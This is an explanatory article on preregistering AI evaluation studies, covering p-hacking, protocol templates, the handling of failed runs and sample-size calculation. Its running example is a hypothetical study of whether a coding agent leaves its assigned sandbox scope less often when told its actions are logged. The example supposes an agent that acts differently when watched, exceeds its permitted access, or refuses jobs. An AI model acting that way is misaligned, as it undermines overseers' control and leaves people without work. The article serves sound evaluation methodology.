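# Preregistering AI evaluation studies, and reporting batches that end underpowered

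## What preregistration is and why AI evaluations call for it

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis in a dated document, the protocol, before the data exist. Clinical trial researchers have long done this, psychologists adopted it in the 2010s, and AI evaluators have only recently begun to. In an AI evaluation, the data are a model's outputs on a set of tasks. The model is usually a large language model, a program that generates text and can often operate other software. A run is one attempt by one model at one task under one condition, and an arm is all the runs under one condition. Before seeing any output from the study, an evaluator who preregisters writes down which arms to compare, how many runs to give each, when to stop and how to analyse the results.

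### What a search does to a p-value

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent solves more tasks when the prompt includes an instruction to write a plan first. She runs the agent 100 times with the instruction and 100 times without it. It solves 60 tasks with the instruction and 45 without. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the instruction made no difference, and here it is about 0.03. Many fields treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. Under that convention, when there is no effect, about 5 in 100 tests still come out significant, and these results are called false positives.

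The same data give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 29 percentage points for the gap, which is consistent with both a nearly useless instruction and a very good one. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. The study also had low power from the start. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the true success rates were 60% and 45%, a study of this size would reach significance only about 57% of the time, while researchers usually aim for 80%. A batch, meaning a set of runs launched together under one protocol, is underpowered when it ends with too few usable runs to have its planned power.

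All these figures assume that the evaluator made one comparison. Suppose instead that the instruction has no effect, and she tries five wordings of it on two models with two scoring rules, then reports the combination that appeared to work. If those 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Two scoring rules applied to the same outputs will mostly agree, so the real figure is lower, but even if they agreed perfectly it would be 40%. Her report shows one prompt, one model and a p-value of 0.03, calculated as if she had run only one test.

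Researchers call this p-hacking, and it is hard for outsiders to detect. In an unreviewed preprint, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out that the finding may even look reproducible. Anyone who reruns the reported prompt on the reported model may get similar outputs, since the researcher chose that prompt for the outputs it gave. P-hacking can also happen in good faith. An evaluator who fixes a clumsy prompt, sees a better result and stops there has also searched for a result, and may not realize it.

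Trying 20 combinations is legitimate exploratory analysis. It can suggest a hypothesis but cannot test it on the same data. To test it, the evaluator would commit to the winning combination and then collect 200 runs on new tasks. That analysis is confirmatory, and its chance of a false positive is 5% again. A dated protocol lets readers tell whether a result came from exploratory or confirmatory analysis.

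### From drug trials to language models

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) traces preregistration to medicine, where clinical trials had to be registered long before psychologists discussed the practice. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries.

In 2011 Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data could greatly inflate false-positive rates. Researchers could do this without fraud, just by deciding after seeing the data when to stop collecting, whom to exclude or which outcome to report. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published a large set of replications of psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replicated effects were about half as large.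 Preregistration became one of the most widely endorsed responses to this crisis in psychology. Free services made it easy, including AsPredicted, which offers a short form, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) registry, which passed 100,000 public registrations in 2022. Preregistered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results, though it is harder to tell how much of that preregistration itself causes.

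In a registered report, peer reviewers judge the plan before the experiment takes place, and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the outcome, provided the researchers follow the plan. This addresses journals' preference for positive results, which preregistration alone does not. AI research has made little use of the format. Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, surveyed the twenty top-ranked AI journals for a column in the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none accepted registered reports, although more than 250 journals in other fields did at the time. He could not find a single registered report on an AI topic. This is partly because AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences with one round of review, and a registered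 report needs two. Gundersen also thought the format suited only confirmatory experiments and work that could wait for reviewers. Still, by his earlier count, 81% of the research at top AI conferences was experimental, and he could not make a case against the format.

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) was an early proposal to preregister studies in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the field's main archive for the words "preregister" and "preregistration" and found four papers, two of which shared a preregistration of their own. They drafted preregistration questions for several kinds of study, including error analyses, where researchers read through a system's mistakes with some expectation of what they will find. They also responded to the statisticians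 Gelman and Loken, who had complained that their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data and could not have been stated ahead of time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggested that researchers explore the data first and then preregister a follow-up, for instance on a newly collected test set.

### The choices open to an evaluator

In 2021 the typical language experiment still had a fixed test set and a standard metric, which limited how far a researcher could search for a favorable result. Many current evaluations have neither. The evaluator writes the prompts, builds the environment in which the model acts and decides what counts as success. Vaccaro lists some thirty such choices for experiments with AI agents. The table groups the ones that matter most to an evaluator.

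| Choice | How it can bend a result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Switching to another release or provider after early results, and leaving the rest out of the report |
| Prompt | Rewording, reordering or adding examples until the expected behaviour appears |
| Decoding settings | Adjusting temperature and top-p, which control how random the output is, or the random seed |
| Budget and tools | Allowing one arm more text, more turns or better tools than another |
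| Tasks and number of runs | Dropping items afterwards, or collecting more runs in some arms than in others |
| Retries and refusals | Asking again after a failure, or choosing late whether a refusal counts as a failure or as missing data |
| Parsing | Changing the rule that extracts an answer from free text once its effect on the score is known |
| Judge | Changing the model that grades the answers, or its grading instructions |
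| Metric and analysis | Picking among accuracy, win rate and success in any of several attempts, or among statistical tests and exclusion rules |

With a dozen prompts, three models, four temperatures, three retry rules and three metrics to choose from, one study has 1,296 possible versions, many of them defensible. Experiments on people are also flexible, but each new version requires money, weeks of work and an ethics review. A conventional benchmark is cheap to rerun but leaves less to vary. Vaccaro argues that experiments with AI agents combine the flexibility of human experiments with the low cost of benchmarks.

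The largest measurement of how far such choices can move a conclusion comes from a related use of language models, labelling texts for social science. In the preprint *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They treated the results from human labels as the truth. By choosing among the models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and could have hidden 98.1% of the real effects. In 68.3% of the cases with a true difference, the researcher could have made the effect significant in the wrong direction.

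An honest researcher who picked a reasonable configuration at random would also reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses when using the strongest models in the study, most often by missing a real effect. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in that risk, so careful prompting offered little protection. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the configuration and reporting every combination tried.

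Their figures do not apply directly to evaluations. Their study used the model to measure texts that people had written, whereas an evaluation tests the model itself, and a coding task with automatic checks leaves less room for distorted labels. The figures also measure what a search could achieve, not how often researchers carry one out.

### One question, 2,430 answers

Vaccaro ran a simulation closer to the evaluator's situation, in which the research question was about the models' own behaviour. It concerned anchoring, people's tendency to let a number they have just seen pull their next estimate towards it. Anchoring is among the most thoroughly replicated findings about human judgement, so it is natural to ask whether language models show it too.

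The design crossed every option with every other:

- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama)
- three system prompts: one giving the model a human-like persona, one offering an incentive, and none at all
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer
- three ways of delivering the anchor: as an explicit comparison, embedded in the question, or as an incidental detail
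- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, keep or drop

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro computed an anchoring index, which is near zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

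A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, with a defensible method for each. Vaccaro adds that, more worryingly, the researcher could write that three models from different families all show consistent human-like anchoring. Readers would take that as a check on robustness, though the researcher would have selected those findings from a much larger set of results, most of which show something else.

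Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models really anchor. That restraint is right, because the spread has several causes. Of the six factors, only the outlier rule is a decision about analysis. The other five change which model answers or what it reads, and models may differ from one another or anchor on some questions and not others. Dividing a study into 2,430 parts also produces some variation by chance, and few researchers would publish a claim about anchoring from a single question. Part of the spread is therefore a reason to make narrower claims, whether or not anyone preregisters. The simulation does establish that a claim like "language models show anchoring" can't be judged true or false until someone specifies which models, prompts and questions it covers, and that an evaluator who chooses them after seeing the results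 can also choose which conclusion the study supports.

### "A dollar and thirty seconds"

The best-known objection to preregistering AI experiments comes from Horton (2023), *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, which predates most of the literature. Horton thought preregistration was unlikely to work for these experiments. He argued that registries work for human experiments because each one has a fixed cost, and he could not see what a registry would add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. He preferred a norm of "push button" reproducibility, in which researchers publish their code so that anyone can copy it, insert their own access keys, rerun the experiment and see whether the result survives a small change of wording.

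Vaccaro argues that the low cost of AI evaluations is a reason to preregister them. Cost used to limit how many versions of a study researchers could try. Now that it doesn't, something else has to restrain them, and a public commitment can. She compares this to meta-analysis, the pooling of published studies. Reanalysis there is also nearly free, yet researchers endorse a registry, PROSPERO, because there are so many ways to choose which studies and outcomes to include.

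She is plainly right that some constraint is needed. Runs are cheap enough that a researcher can do 20 tests in an afternoon, which carries the 64% chance of at least one false positive given above. Horton's objection is also narrower than it looks. He proposed using language models to study people indirectly, with simulations as pilots for later experiments on humans. Those experiments would probably expose a false positive from a pilot, but an evaluation of a model often has no later study to catch one.

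Vaccaro's reply is weaker on whether preregistration can supply the friction. Its protection depends on the data not existing yet, but anyone can run a released model at any time. An evaluator can run the whole search in private, register the winning configuration and then present the data as collected afterward. To address this, Vaccaro's protocol template requires a history of pilot tests and a statement that data collection has not begun, though she concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie. Thomas and colleagues go further, arguing that traditional preregistration cannot protect this kind of research at all.

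How well a confirmatory batch guards against a misleading pilot depends largely on what is new in the batch. If the evaluator registers her favourite configuration and then runs it on fresh tasks, an effect that appeared in the pilot by chance will usually disappear. If she reruns the same tasks at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same output every time, she only repeats her pilot. And if the winning prompt really does make this particular model more likely to give the desired answer, the effect will appear even on fresh tasks, and the reader will not learn that four other wordings failed to produce it.

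Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers cannot search that model for a favorable result before registering, because it does not exist yet. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a known answer: spotting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, where there should be none, and judging which of two consecutive food diaries had fewer calories, which should be the later one half the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations, a configuration that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also preregistered a trial, in which 6 of 7 such configurations failed on the next model. The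 median wait for a new release was about ten days.

The protocol is sensible, but these results are weaker evidence for it than they seem. On the diary task, a configuration counted as producing a false effect if it favoured the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A fair coin does that 31% of the time. A conventional one-sided test would have required 59, which only two of the 44 cases reached. About a quarter of all the usable combinations in the diary results reached 53, so even if one model's result had no bearing on another's, roughly three in four would be expected to fall short on the next model, which is close to the 73% figure. This supports the modest claim that a configuration chosen for its effect on one model is no more likely than any other to produce a false effect on the next. It leaves open whether a prompt that strongly manipulates one model would fail on its successor.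 An evaluator studying one particular model, as in a safety test before release, also gains nothing by waiting for the next one and needs fresh tasks instead.

### Whether open code is enough

Horton's alternative has become an argument against preregistration. The argument is that machine-learning researchers already publish their code and AI experiments are cheap to repeat, so anyone who doubts a result can check it. In a later version of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning acknowledge that it is easy to try prompts until one gives the desired response. As remedies, they propose public code and robustness checks that the researcher only partly controls, such as translating a prompt into another language and back.

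Vaccaro answers that published code lets others repeat only the analysis the researcher settled on. A reader can reproduce the result without knowing how many other pipelines the researcher tried first. She adds that reconstructing that history falls to reviewers with deadlines and outsiders who must pay for their own runs, so often nobody does it, even though the original researcher knows the whole history and could disclose it. Thomas and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can be selective about which robustness checks they report.

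The first part of this reply is hard to dispute, since code for the evaluator's winning combination would run and return her p-value of 0.03. The second part is an assertion about how people behave, for which Vaccaro offers no measurements, and it could become less true as automated reruns get cheaper. Open code also lets an outsider run forty other wordings and see whether the finding holds beyond the one the evaluator committed to, which a preregistered study of a single prompt cannot show. Vaccaro addresses that limitation by proposing that evaluators preregister the whole set of prompts and models, along with the rule for combining their results, and her template includes sharing code. But code for a hosted model stops working when the provider withdraws the model, as Horton noted of OpenAI. After that, a sceptical reader has little left to examine except the evaluator's saved outputs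 and the plan she filed.

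## Writing the protocol

A plan restrains an evaluator only where it leaves her one option. If she writes "we will exclude failed runs", she can still decide later what counts as a failure. Much of writing a protocol is finding phrases like this and replacing them with rules that a stranger could apply to the saved outputs and get the same answer.

An evaluator might study a coding agent by giving it jobs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with a list of the files and network addresses it may use for each job. She thinks the agent acts outside this assigned scope in about 30% of runs, for instance by editing a configuration file unrelated to the job, and she wants to know whether telling it that the system logs its actions would lower that share to 20%. She randomly assigns each task from a large pool of distinct tasks to one of two arms and runs the agent on it once. The prompt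 includes a notice about logging in only one arm.

### From a vague hypothesis to a testable one

Her first draft might read:

> Monitoring affects how safely agents behave. We will measure the rate of unsafe behaviour.

Almost any result would fit this. "Affects" covers a rise as well as a fall. "Monitoring" could mean the notice or the logging itself, which happens in both arms. "Unsafe" is undefined, and "rate" has no denominator, so she could measure unsafe actions per run, unsafe actions as a share of all actions, or the share of runs with at least one unsafe action. If "unsafe" had two possible definitions and she could include either all runs or only completed ones, she would have 12 results to choose from after a single batch.

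On the form *OSF Pre-registration*, researchers list specific, testable hypotheses and give the direction of any directional one. A version that meets this standard would be:

> This study tests whether a notice that the system logs its actions makes this agent less likely to act outside its assigned scope. We hypothesize that the share of valid runs with at least one out-of-scope action is lower with the notice than without it, and we expect 20% against 30%. The primary outcome is this share in each arm, and the effect is the share with the notice minus the share without it. An out-of-scope action is any command that tries to change a file or contact a network address that is not on the task's list, including attempts that the sandbox blocks. A run is valid if the complete prompt reached the model.

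She scores each run as a whole because one run with forty stray edits would otherwise outweigh dozens of clean ones. She counts blocked attempts because she is studying what the agent tries to do, not how well the sandbox contains it. She names a single primary outcome and lists the share of jobs completed as a secondary one. An agent that refuses every job never leaves its scope, so the completion rate can show whether the agent became more careful or merely did less.

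### The model, the prompts and the settings

Vaccaro asks for a model's full version identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4". For a hosted model she adds the version of the provider's interface and the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For a model with downloadable weights, the evaluator gives the hash of the exact file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and any quantization, meaning compression of the weights to lower precision. (An evaluator who registers for a model not yet released writes an eligibility rule here instead.)

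The protocol should include the prompts word for word, along with the system message, the tool descriptions and any worked examples. In the logging study, this includes the notice, such as "The system logs all your actions", and its position. While writing the protocol, the evaluator also has to decide exactly what the other arm will get. If it gets nothing, a gap between the arms might come from having an extra sentence rather than from what it says. A neutral sentence of similar length, perhaps about the server's time zone, would address that.

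Generating the final prompts for both arms and comparing them line by line is worthwhile because it can catch errors like one that Liu and Wang (2026) disclose in *HESP*, an unreviewed preprint. They built a controller that chooses which queries a small language model makes while investigating a security alert, and wanted to know whether the controller's ranking of queries beat a random choice. In their initial study, the model in the random arm could see the ranking. In a later study, they gave the model an identical prompt whichever method chose the queries, and wrote an automated test to check that the prompt stayed identical.

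The protocol should also specify decoding settings, such as temperature, top-p and the random seed, and limits on tokens, turns and time. The turn limit matters a great deal for the logging study. If each turn had a 1% chance of leaving scope, about 30% of 35-turn runs and 50% of 70-turn runs would include an out-of-scope action. A 30% baseline is therefore hard to interpret without the turn limit, and a higher limit in one arm could by itself create a difference between arms.

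### The scorer

The evaluator can score her runs with a short script that compares every command in the log with the task's list. She registers the script itself, because a verbal description would leave it unclear how to score odd cases, such as a temporary file that the agent creates and then deletes.

Liu and Wang's results show how much such a rule can matter. Their scorer accepted a diagnosis only if it cited an observation that the true cause alone produces. In their last study, where the controller chose the queries and decided when to stop, the model Llama-3.1-8B passed in 66 of 72 episodes (91.7%). In the other six, the controller had named the right cause by ruling out the alternatives, so a scorer that checked only the answer would have given 100%. Liu and Wang had anticipated these failures in the protocol, so readers need not wonder whether they picked the rule to suit the result.

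Evaluators often use another language model as a judge when behaviour is too varied for a script to score. Vaccaro's template requires the judge's version, its full instructions and a procedure for cases where judges disagree or refuse to answer. A judge's errors shrink the measured effect. Suppose a judge misses 20% of the runs that leave scope and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. True shares of 30% and 20% would then appear as 27.5% and 20%, so a 10-point gap would shrink to 7.5 points. An evaluator who knows roughly how often the judge errs can allow for this when choosing the number of runs.

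### Which failures to rerun and which to count

Agents can refuse a task, time out, crash, or produce commands that the software cannot parse. The evaluator has to decide how to treat these runs before seeing the counts, because she could defend more than one treatment and the choice can change the result. Suppose she launches 300 runs in each arm. Without the notice, 84 runs leave scope and 20 end in a refusal. With the notice, 60 leave scope and 60 end in a refusal. If she counts every run, 28% leave scope without the notice and 20% with it, and a standard test gives a p-value of 0.02. If she drops the refusals, the shares are 30% and 25%, and the p-value is 0.20. Rerunning each refused task until the agent agrees to do it would tend to give much the same result as dropping the refusals.

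Vaccaro requires the choice but leaves it to the researcher. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) offers a principle for making it. The paper is an unreviewed protocol for a study of how the language of a question and the language a model reasons in affect accuracy and cost. The study has no results yet. Its core schedule crosses 240 problems with three models, three limits on reasoning length and 22 combinations of languages, for a total of 47,520 runs.

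They count whatever happens as an outcome once the complete request, with its language already assigned, enters software that could reject it because of its contents. They list twelve ways a run can end, including an overlong prompt, a rejection by a content filter, exhausted memory, a timeout and a malformed answer, and count only a correct answer as a success. They allow one replacement run if a network, machine or startup fault occurs before the request reaches that software and they can show that the fault was unrelated to the assigned language. The replacement gets a new identifier, and the record of the failed attempt stays in place.

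The researchers don't rerun or drop failed runs, because the condition under study can cause the failure. The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so a prompt may be too long because of its language. Rerunning or dropping those runs would remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. For similar reasons, they analyse each run under its assigned language, even when the model reasoned in another one. Clinical researchers call this intention-to-treat. In the logging study, it means keeping every run in the notice arm, even those where the agent gives no sign of having read the notice.

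Zhu and Wang apply the rule even to crashes of the software that runs the model, though a crash also triggers a review. This can attribute the evaluator's own faults to the model, but the effect is usually small. If 5% of runs in each arm crashed at random and all counted as successes, or all as failures, a gap of 10 points would shrink to 9.5. Unequal crash rates are more worrying, so the evaluator should report the number of each kind of failure in each arm.

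Their scoring does not transfer directly to a study of misbehaviour. When the outcome is a correct answer, treating every abnormal ending as a failure is harsh on the model. When the outcome is an out-of-scope action, treating every abnormal ending as "no such action" flatters it. An agent that wanders out of scope may take longer and hit the time limit, or may crash the sandbox by deleting something the sandbox needs. Discarding those runs would remove some of the behaviour in question. The evaluator could adapt the rule like this:

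| Event | How she scores it | Rerun? |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox fails to start, or the prompt never reaches the model | Not a valid run | Once, keeping both records |
| A content filter rejects the prompt after it reaches the model, or the agent refuses the job | Valid, with any out-of-scope actions before the refusal counted | No |
| The agent writes a command that the software cannot parse | Not an action; the agent sees the error and may try again once | No |
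| The agent runs out of time, tokens or turns | Valid, scored on its actions up to that point | No |
| The sandbox crashes partway through | Valid, scored on its actions up to that point | No |
| The log of actions is lost | Counted as out of scope, with a second analysis that counts it as in scope | No |

The second attempt at a malformed command differs from a rerun because it takes place inside the run, follows the same rule in both arms, and is part of the system she is testing. Liu and Wang also allowed one retry, after returning the invalid reply to the model with an error message, and counted an episode that still ended in malformed output as a failure.

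The last row is based on Zhu and Wang's treatment of missing measurements. If a power reading is corrupt, they keep the model's answer and calculate the result under the least favourable values the missing reading could have had. With six lost logs in each arm of 300, the true gap could differ from the reported one by up to two points in either direction.

### The planned test and the exploratory list

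Once the evaluator has defined the outcome, she can describe the main analysis in a few lines. She will compare the two shares with a two-sided test of two proportions at the 5% level and report the difference with a 95% confidence interval. She will treat the hypothesis as supported if the p-value is below 0.05 and the share is lower with the notice. She expects the share to fall, but uses a two-sided test because it would also matter if the notice made the agent worse. In the protocol, she also fixes the number of runs in each arm, and she can write down beforehand what she would conclude from each possible result.

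Preregistration does not require a significance test. Vaccaro points out that a researcher can also commit to estimating a quantity with an interval, or to measuring how well a model predicts new data.

A study with several primary hypotheses needs a rule to limit the overall rate of false positives. Liu and Wang used the simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-positive rate by the number of tests. When a study had two primary outcomes, they gave each a 97.5% interval rather than a 95% one. They labelled every other comparison exploratory and left it uncorrected.

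The logging study could have a long list of exploratory questions, such as whether the notice works better on some kinds of task, whether the agent mentions the logging in its reasoning, and whether runs that leave scope go less far with the notice. Writing these questions down beforehand doesn't make the answers confirmatory, but it shows which ones the researcher thought of before seeing data. Robustness checks need firmer treatment. If she intends to try two other wordings of the notice, Vaccaro would have her list and report both.

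### Disclosing pilots

An evaluator can hardly write a protocol this detailed without first running the agent. *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org* has researchers state whether they have already collected any data for the study, and includes a note that discourages answering yes. That question is too blunt for AI evaluations, which nearly always need some trial runs. The pilot history in Vaccaro's template is more informative because it covers how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis.

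Zhu and Wang limit what a pilot may decide. Theirs may set the limits on reasoning length, check timeouts, and estimate how variable the results are. It may not choose the languages, the models, the hypotheses or their directions, and it uses problems that never appear in the main study. The evaluator of the logging notice could go one step further and pilot only the arm without the notice. She would then learn whether her sandbox works and whether 30% is a plausible baseline, but would see nothing of the effect. Her disclosure could be as short as this:

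> Before registering, we ran the agent without the notice, once on each of 20 tasks that the study does not use. The agent went out of scope in six of these runs. We fixed one bug in the scorer. We have not run the agent with any version of the notice.

Six in 20 is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. Including the count lets readers see how small the baseline sample is.

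A researcher who expects to change the design after a pilot can register the rule for doing so. Vaccaro's template allows such staged plans. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, and switches to harder items from a reserve set if it exceeds 90%.

Liu and Wang's record is a useful example, with some gaps. Their paper contains four preregistered studies with 7,272 episodes in total. In an appendix, they disclose that they ran software tests of 10 to 16 episodes before freezing the protocols of the last three studies, and that no analysis included these episodes. Before the last study, they also ran a simulation without a language model. The last study tested Llama-3.1-8B, which had never reached a conclusion by itself. The study's two primary outcomes were whether letting the controller end the investigation would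 fix this problem, and whether the controller's choice of queries would still help after that.

The simulation predicted a success rate of about 0.9 on the first outcome if the model still never concluded. Liu and Wang therefore treated that outcome as nearly mechanical and the other as the informative test. The success rate rose from 0 to 0.917, which would look like a successful bold prediction if they had not disclosed the simulation's result. On the informative test, the controller's choices beat the model's own by only 0.056, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so they could not confirm a benefit.

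Liu and Wang do not say in the appendix which models the trial episodes used or what the scores were. They also don't mention any trial runs before the initial study, or state that there were none. The earlier studies also served as large pilots for the later ones. Liu and Wang designed the fourth study around Llama-3.1-8B's failure in all 360 of its episodes in the third. They describe parts of the fourth study as an independent replication because it used a new random seed, but it used the same 24 tasks in an environment they call nearly deterministic. Agreement between the two studies is good evidence about those tasks but much weaker evidence about others.

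### Choosing a template

Vaccaro's template covers most of the fields above and is organised around a single experiment. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a procedure for an entire evaluation project. The procedure is modelled on CRISP-DM, a guide that data-mining teams have used since the late 1990s, and has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions. At step 3.2, the end of planning, the team files its plan in a time-stamped repository, either publicly or for selected reviewers only. At step 6.4 it completes the registration with a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

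The early phases cover matters that Vaccaro's template largely leaves out. Carro and colleagues separate a project's purpose from its technical objectives. For the logging notice, the purpose might be to decide whether to include it in every deployment, and the technical objective would be to estimate the difference between the arms. A team that writes down the purpose may notice that it also needs to know whether the notice makes the agent refuse more work. The plan also covers staff, budget, deadlines and risks, and Carro and colleagues suggest it could supply the requirements for an evaluation contract.

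Some evaluators may run a study first and register it afterwards. Letting a reviewer or an oversight body ask for changes to the plan, even small ones, guards against this, because the data from a study that was secretly finished will not match the revised plan. This works only when someone reviews the plan, which filing it privately does not guarantee.

PREP-Eval is looser about changing the plan after seeing data. Pilots come at step 4.1, after registration, and the team may adjust the protocol if it documents the changes. That is reasonable if the pilot runs stay out of the results. At step 5.1, however, the team explores the full data for unexpected patterns and adjusts the analysis plan. By then it has seen the outcomes, so any analysis it changes is exploratory, even if it documents the change. A team that wants a confirmatory result should first run the registered analysis unchanged.

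Vaccaro's template is the better fit for a research paper that tests a hypothesis about a model's behaviour, because it records the prompts, settings and pilots that reviewers will mostly want to know about. PREP-Eval suits a team that evaluates systems for a client, a regulator or its own product, particularly a small or medium-sized team with no established procedure, the group Carro and colleagues think will benefit most. A team using PREP-Eval could also copy Vaccaro's fields into the plan it files at step 3.2. Neither template has much of a track record. Vaccaro reports no trial of hers. Five of PREP-Eval's six worked examples reconstruct studies that other researchers had already finished, and the sixth is hypothetical. The project page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, lists the manuscript as under review.

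## Choosing the sample size

The evaluator calculates the number of runs per arm from the shares she expects in the two arms, the false-positive rate she will accept and the power she wants. For the logging study, the expected shares are 30% and 20%, the test is two-sided at the 5% level, and the power is 80%.

### From two shares to 294 runs

Suppose the agent's true rate of leaving its scope is 30% without the notice and 20% with it. In a study with n runs per arm, the observed gap will vary by chance around the true gap of 10 points. The standard error, the typical size of that variation, is √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / n), or √(0.37 / n). The significance test assumes that the notice has no effect and both arms have the same rate. It uses the average, 25%, as that rate, which gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / n), or √(0.375 / n).

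The result is significant when the observed gap is more than 1.96 of the test's standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to pass that threshold, the true gap must lie 0.842 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.842 standard errors below its centre. So the evaluator needs

> 0.10 = 1.96 × √(0.375 / n) + 0.842 × √(0.37 / n)

and solving for n gives

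> n = (1.96 × √0.375 + 0.842 × √0.37)² / 0.10² = 293.2

She rounds up to 294 runs per arm, or 588 in all. *Statistical primer*, an introduction for medical researchers, gives the general formula, which has the same form but allows other shares. At this sample size the threshold is about 7 points, so the study would detect a true gap of 7 points only half the time.

The gap matters more than anything else in the formula, since halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs.

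| Share leaving scope with the notice (30% without it) | Runs per arm | Runs in all |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,251 | 2,502 |
| 20% | 294 | 588 |
| 15% | 121 | 242 |
| 10% | 62 | 124 |

Other choices in the protocol also change the required sample size. Raising the power to 90% requires 392 runs per arm. Adding a second primary outcome, with a Bonferroni correction, requires 356. If she scored the runs with the imperfect judge described earlier, which narrows the gap to 7.5 points, she would need 505. These figures are for valid runs, so if she expected to lose 2% of runs even after reruns, she would launch 300 per arm in the original design. Interim looks at the results also require a larger sample.

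### The smallest effect worth detecting

The evaluator should base her sample size on the smallest effect that would change a decision, rather than on the effect she expects. Here the two are the same. She expects the notice to lower the share to 20%, a drop of 10 points, and her team would add the notice to every deployment if it prevented out-of-scope actions in 10 of every 100 runs. They would not add it for a smaller effect, because the notice might also make the agent refuse legitimate jobs. If she expected a drop of 15 points but would still act on 10, she should plan for 10, which would give her 99% power if the drop was in fact 15. If she would act on 5 points, she needs 1,251 runs per arm, or she has to accept that her study may miss an effect she cares about.

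Medical researchers often base the sample size on a difference they consider clinically important. In an example from *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, the researchers treat a 5-percentage-point difference in repeat operations as clinically important, take rates of 5% and 10% from earlier literature, and calculate that they need 433 patients per group. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI evaluations, in which the evaluator sets the target effect beforehand and uses a pilot only to estimate the variance.

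Taking the effect from the pilot as well can leave the study underpowered. *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G\*Power software*, a tutorial on a popular free program, gives an example in which a pilot finds rates of 30% and 10%, and the program uses them to calculate a sample size of 62 patients per group. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, a study of that size would have only about 25% power.

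Small pilots often give a poor estimate of the true gap between arms. With 20 runs per arm and true shares of 30% and 20%, about 95% of pilots would show a gap somewhere between 37 points in the expected direction and 17 points in the wrong one. Evaluators are also more likely to continue after an encouraging pilot, so the gaps used in sample-size calculations tend to be too large, just as significant results from small studies tend to overstate effects.

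A pilot is more useful for estimating the baseline, though a small one leaves a wide range. The range from the evaluator's own pilot was 15% to 52%. Detecting a 10-point drop would take 141 runs per arm if the baseline is 15% and 390 if it is 52%. She should also decide whether she cares about the drop in percentage points or as a proportion of the baseline. Cutting a 15% baseline by a third is a drop of only 5 points, which takes 686 runs per arm to detect.

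### Repeated runs on the same task

The figure of 294 applies only if every run uses a different task. Many evaluators have fewer tasks than that and run each one several times. Repeated runs add less information than runs on new tasks because the agent goes out of scope much more often on some tasks than on others.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes of runs on the same task are. It is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks, so it is 0 if the agent is equally likely to leave scope on every task and 1 if every run on a task ends the same way. Suppose ρ is 0.3 in the arm without the notice, where 30% of runs leave scope. If the agent leaves scope in one run, the chance that it does so in another run on the same task is 51%.

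With m runs per task, the evaluator has to multiply her sample by the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. If the arms use different tasks, she needs 294 × 2.5 = 735 runs per arm. Rounding up to whole tasks gives 123 tasks with six runs each, or 738 runs per arm.

If she kept to 294 runs per arm, on 49 tasks, each arm would give as much information as about 118 independent runs, and her power would fall to about 42%. Analysing the runs as if they were independent would be even worse, because her chance of a false positive would be about 22% instead of 5%, and preregistering the analysis would not lower it.

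More repeats cannot make up for too few tasks. However many times the agent runs a task, the results are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent runs, about 3.3 here. With fewer than 89 tasks per arm, the evaluator could not reach the equivalent of 294 independent runs.

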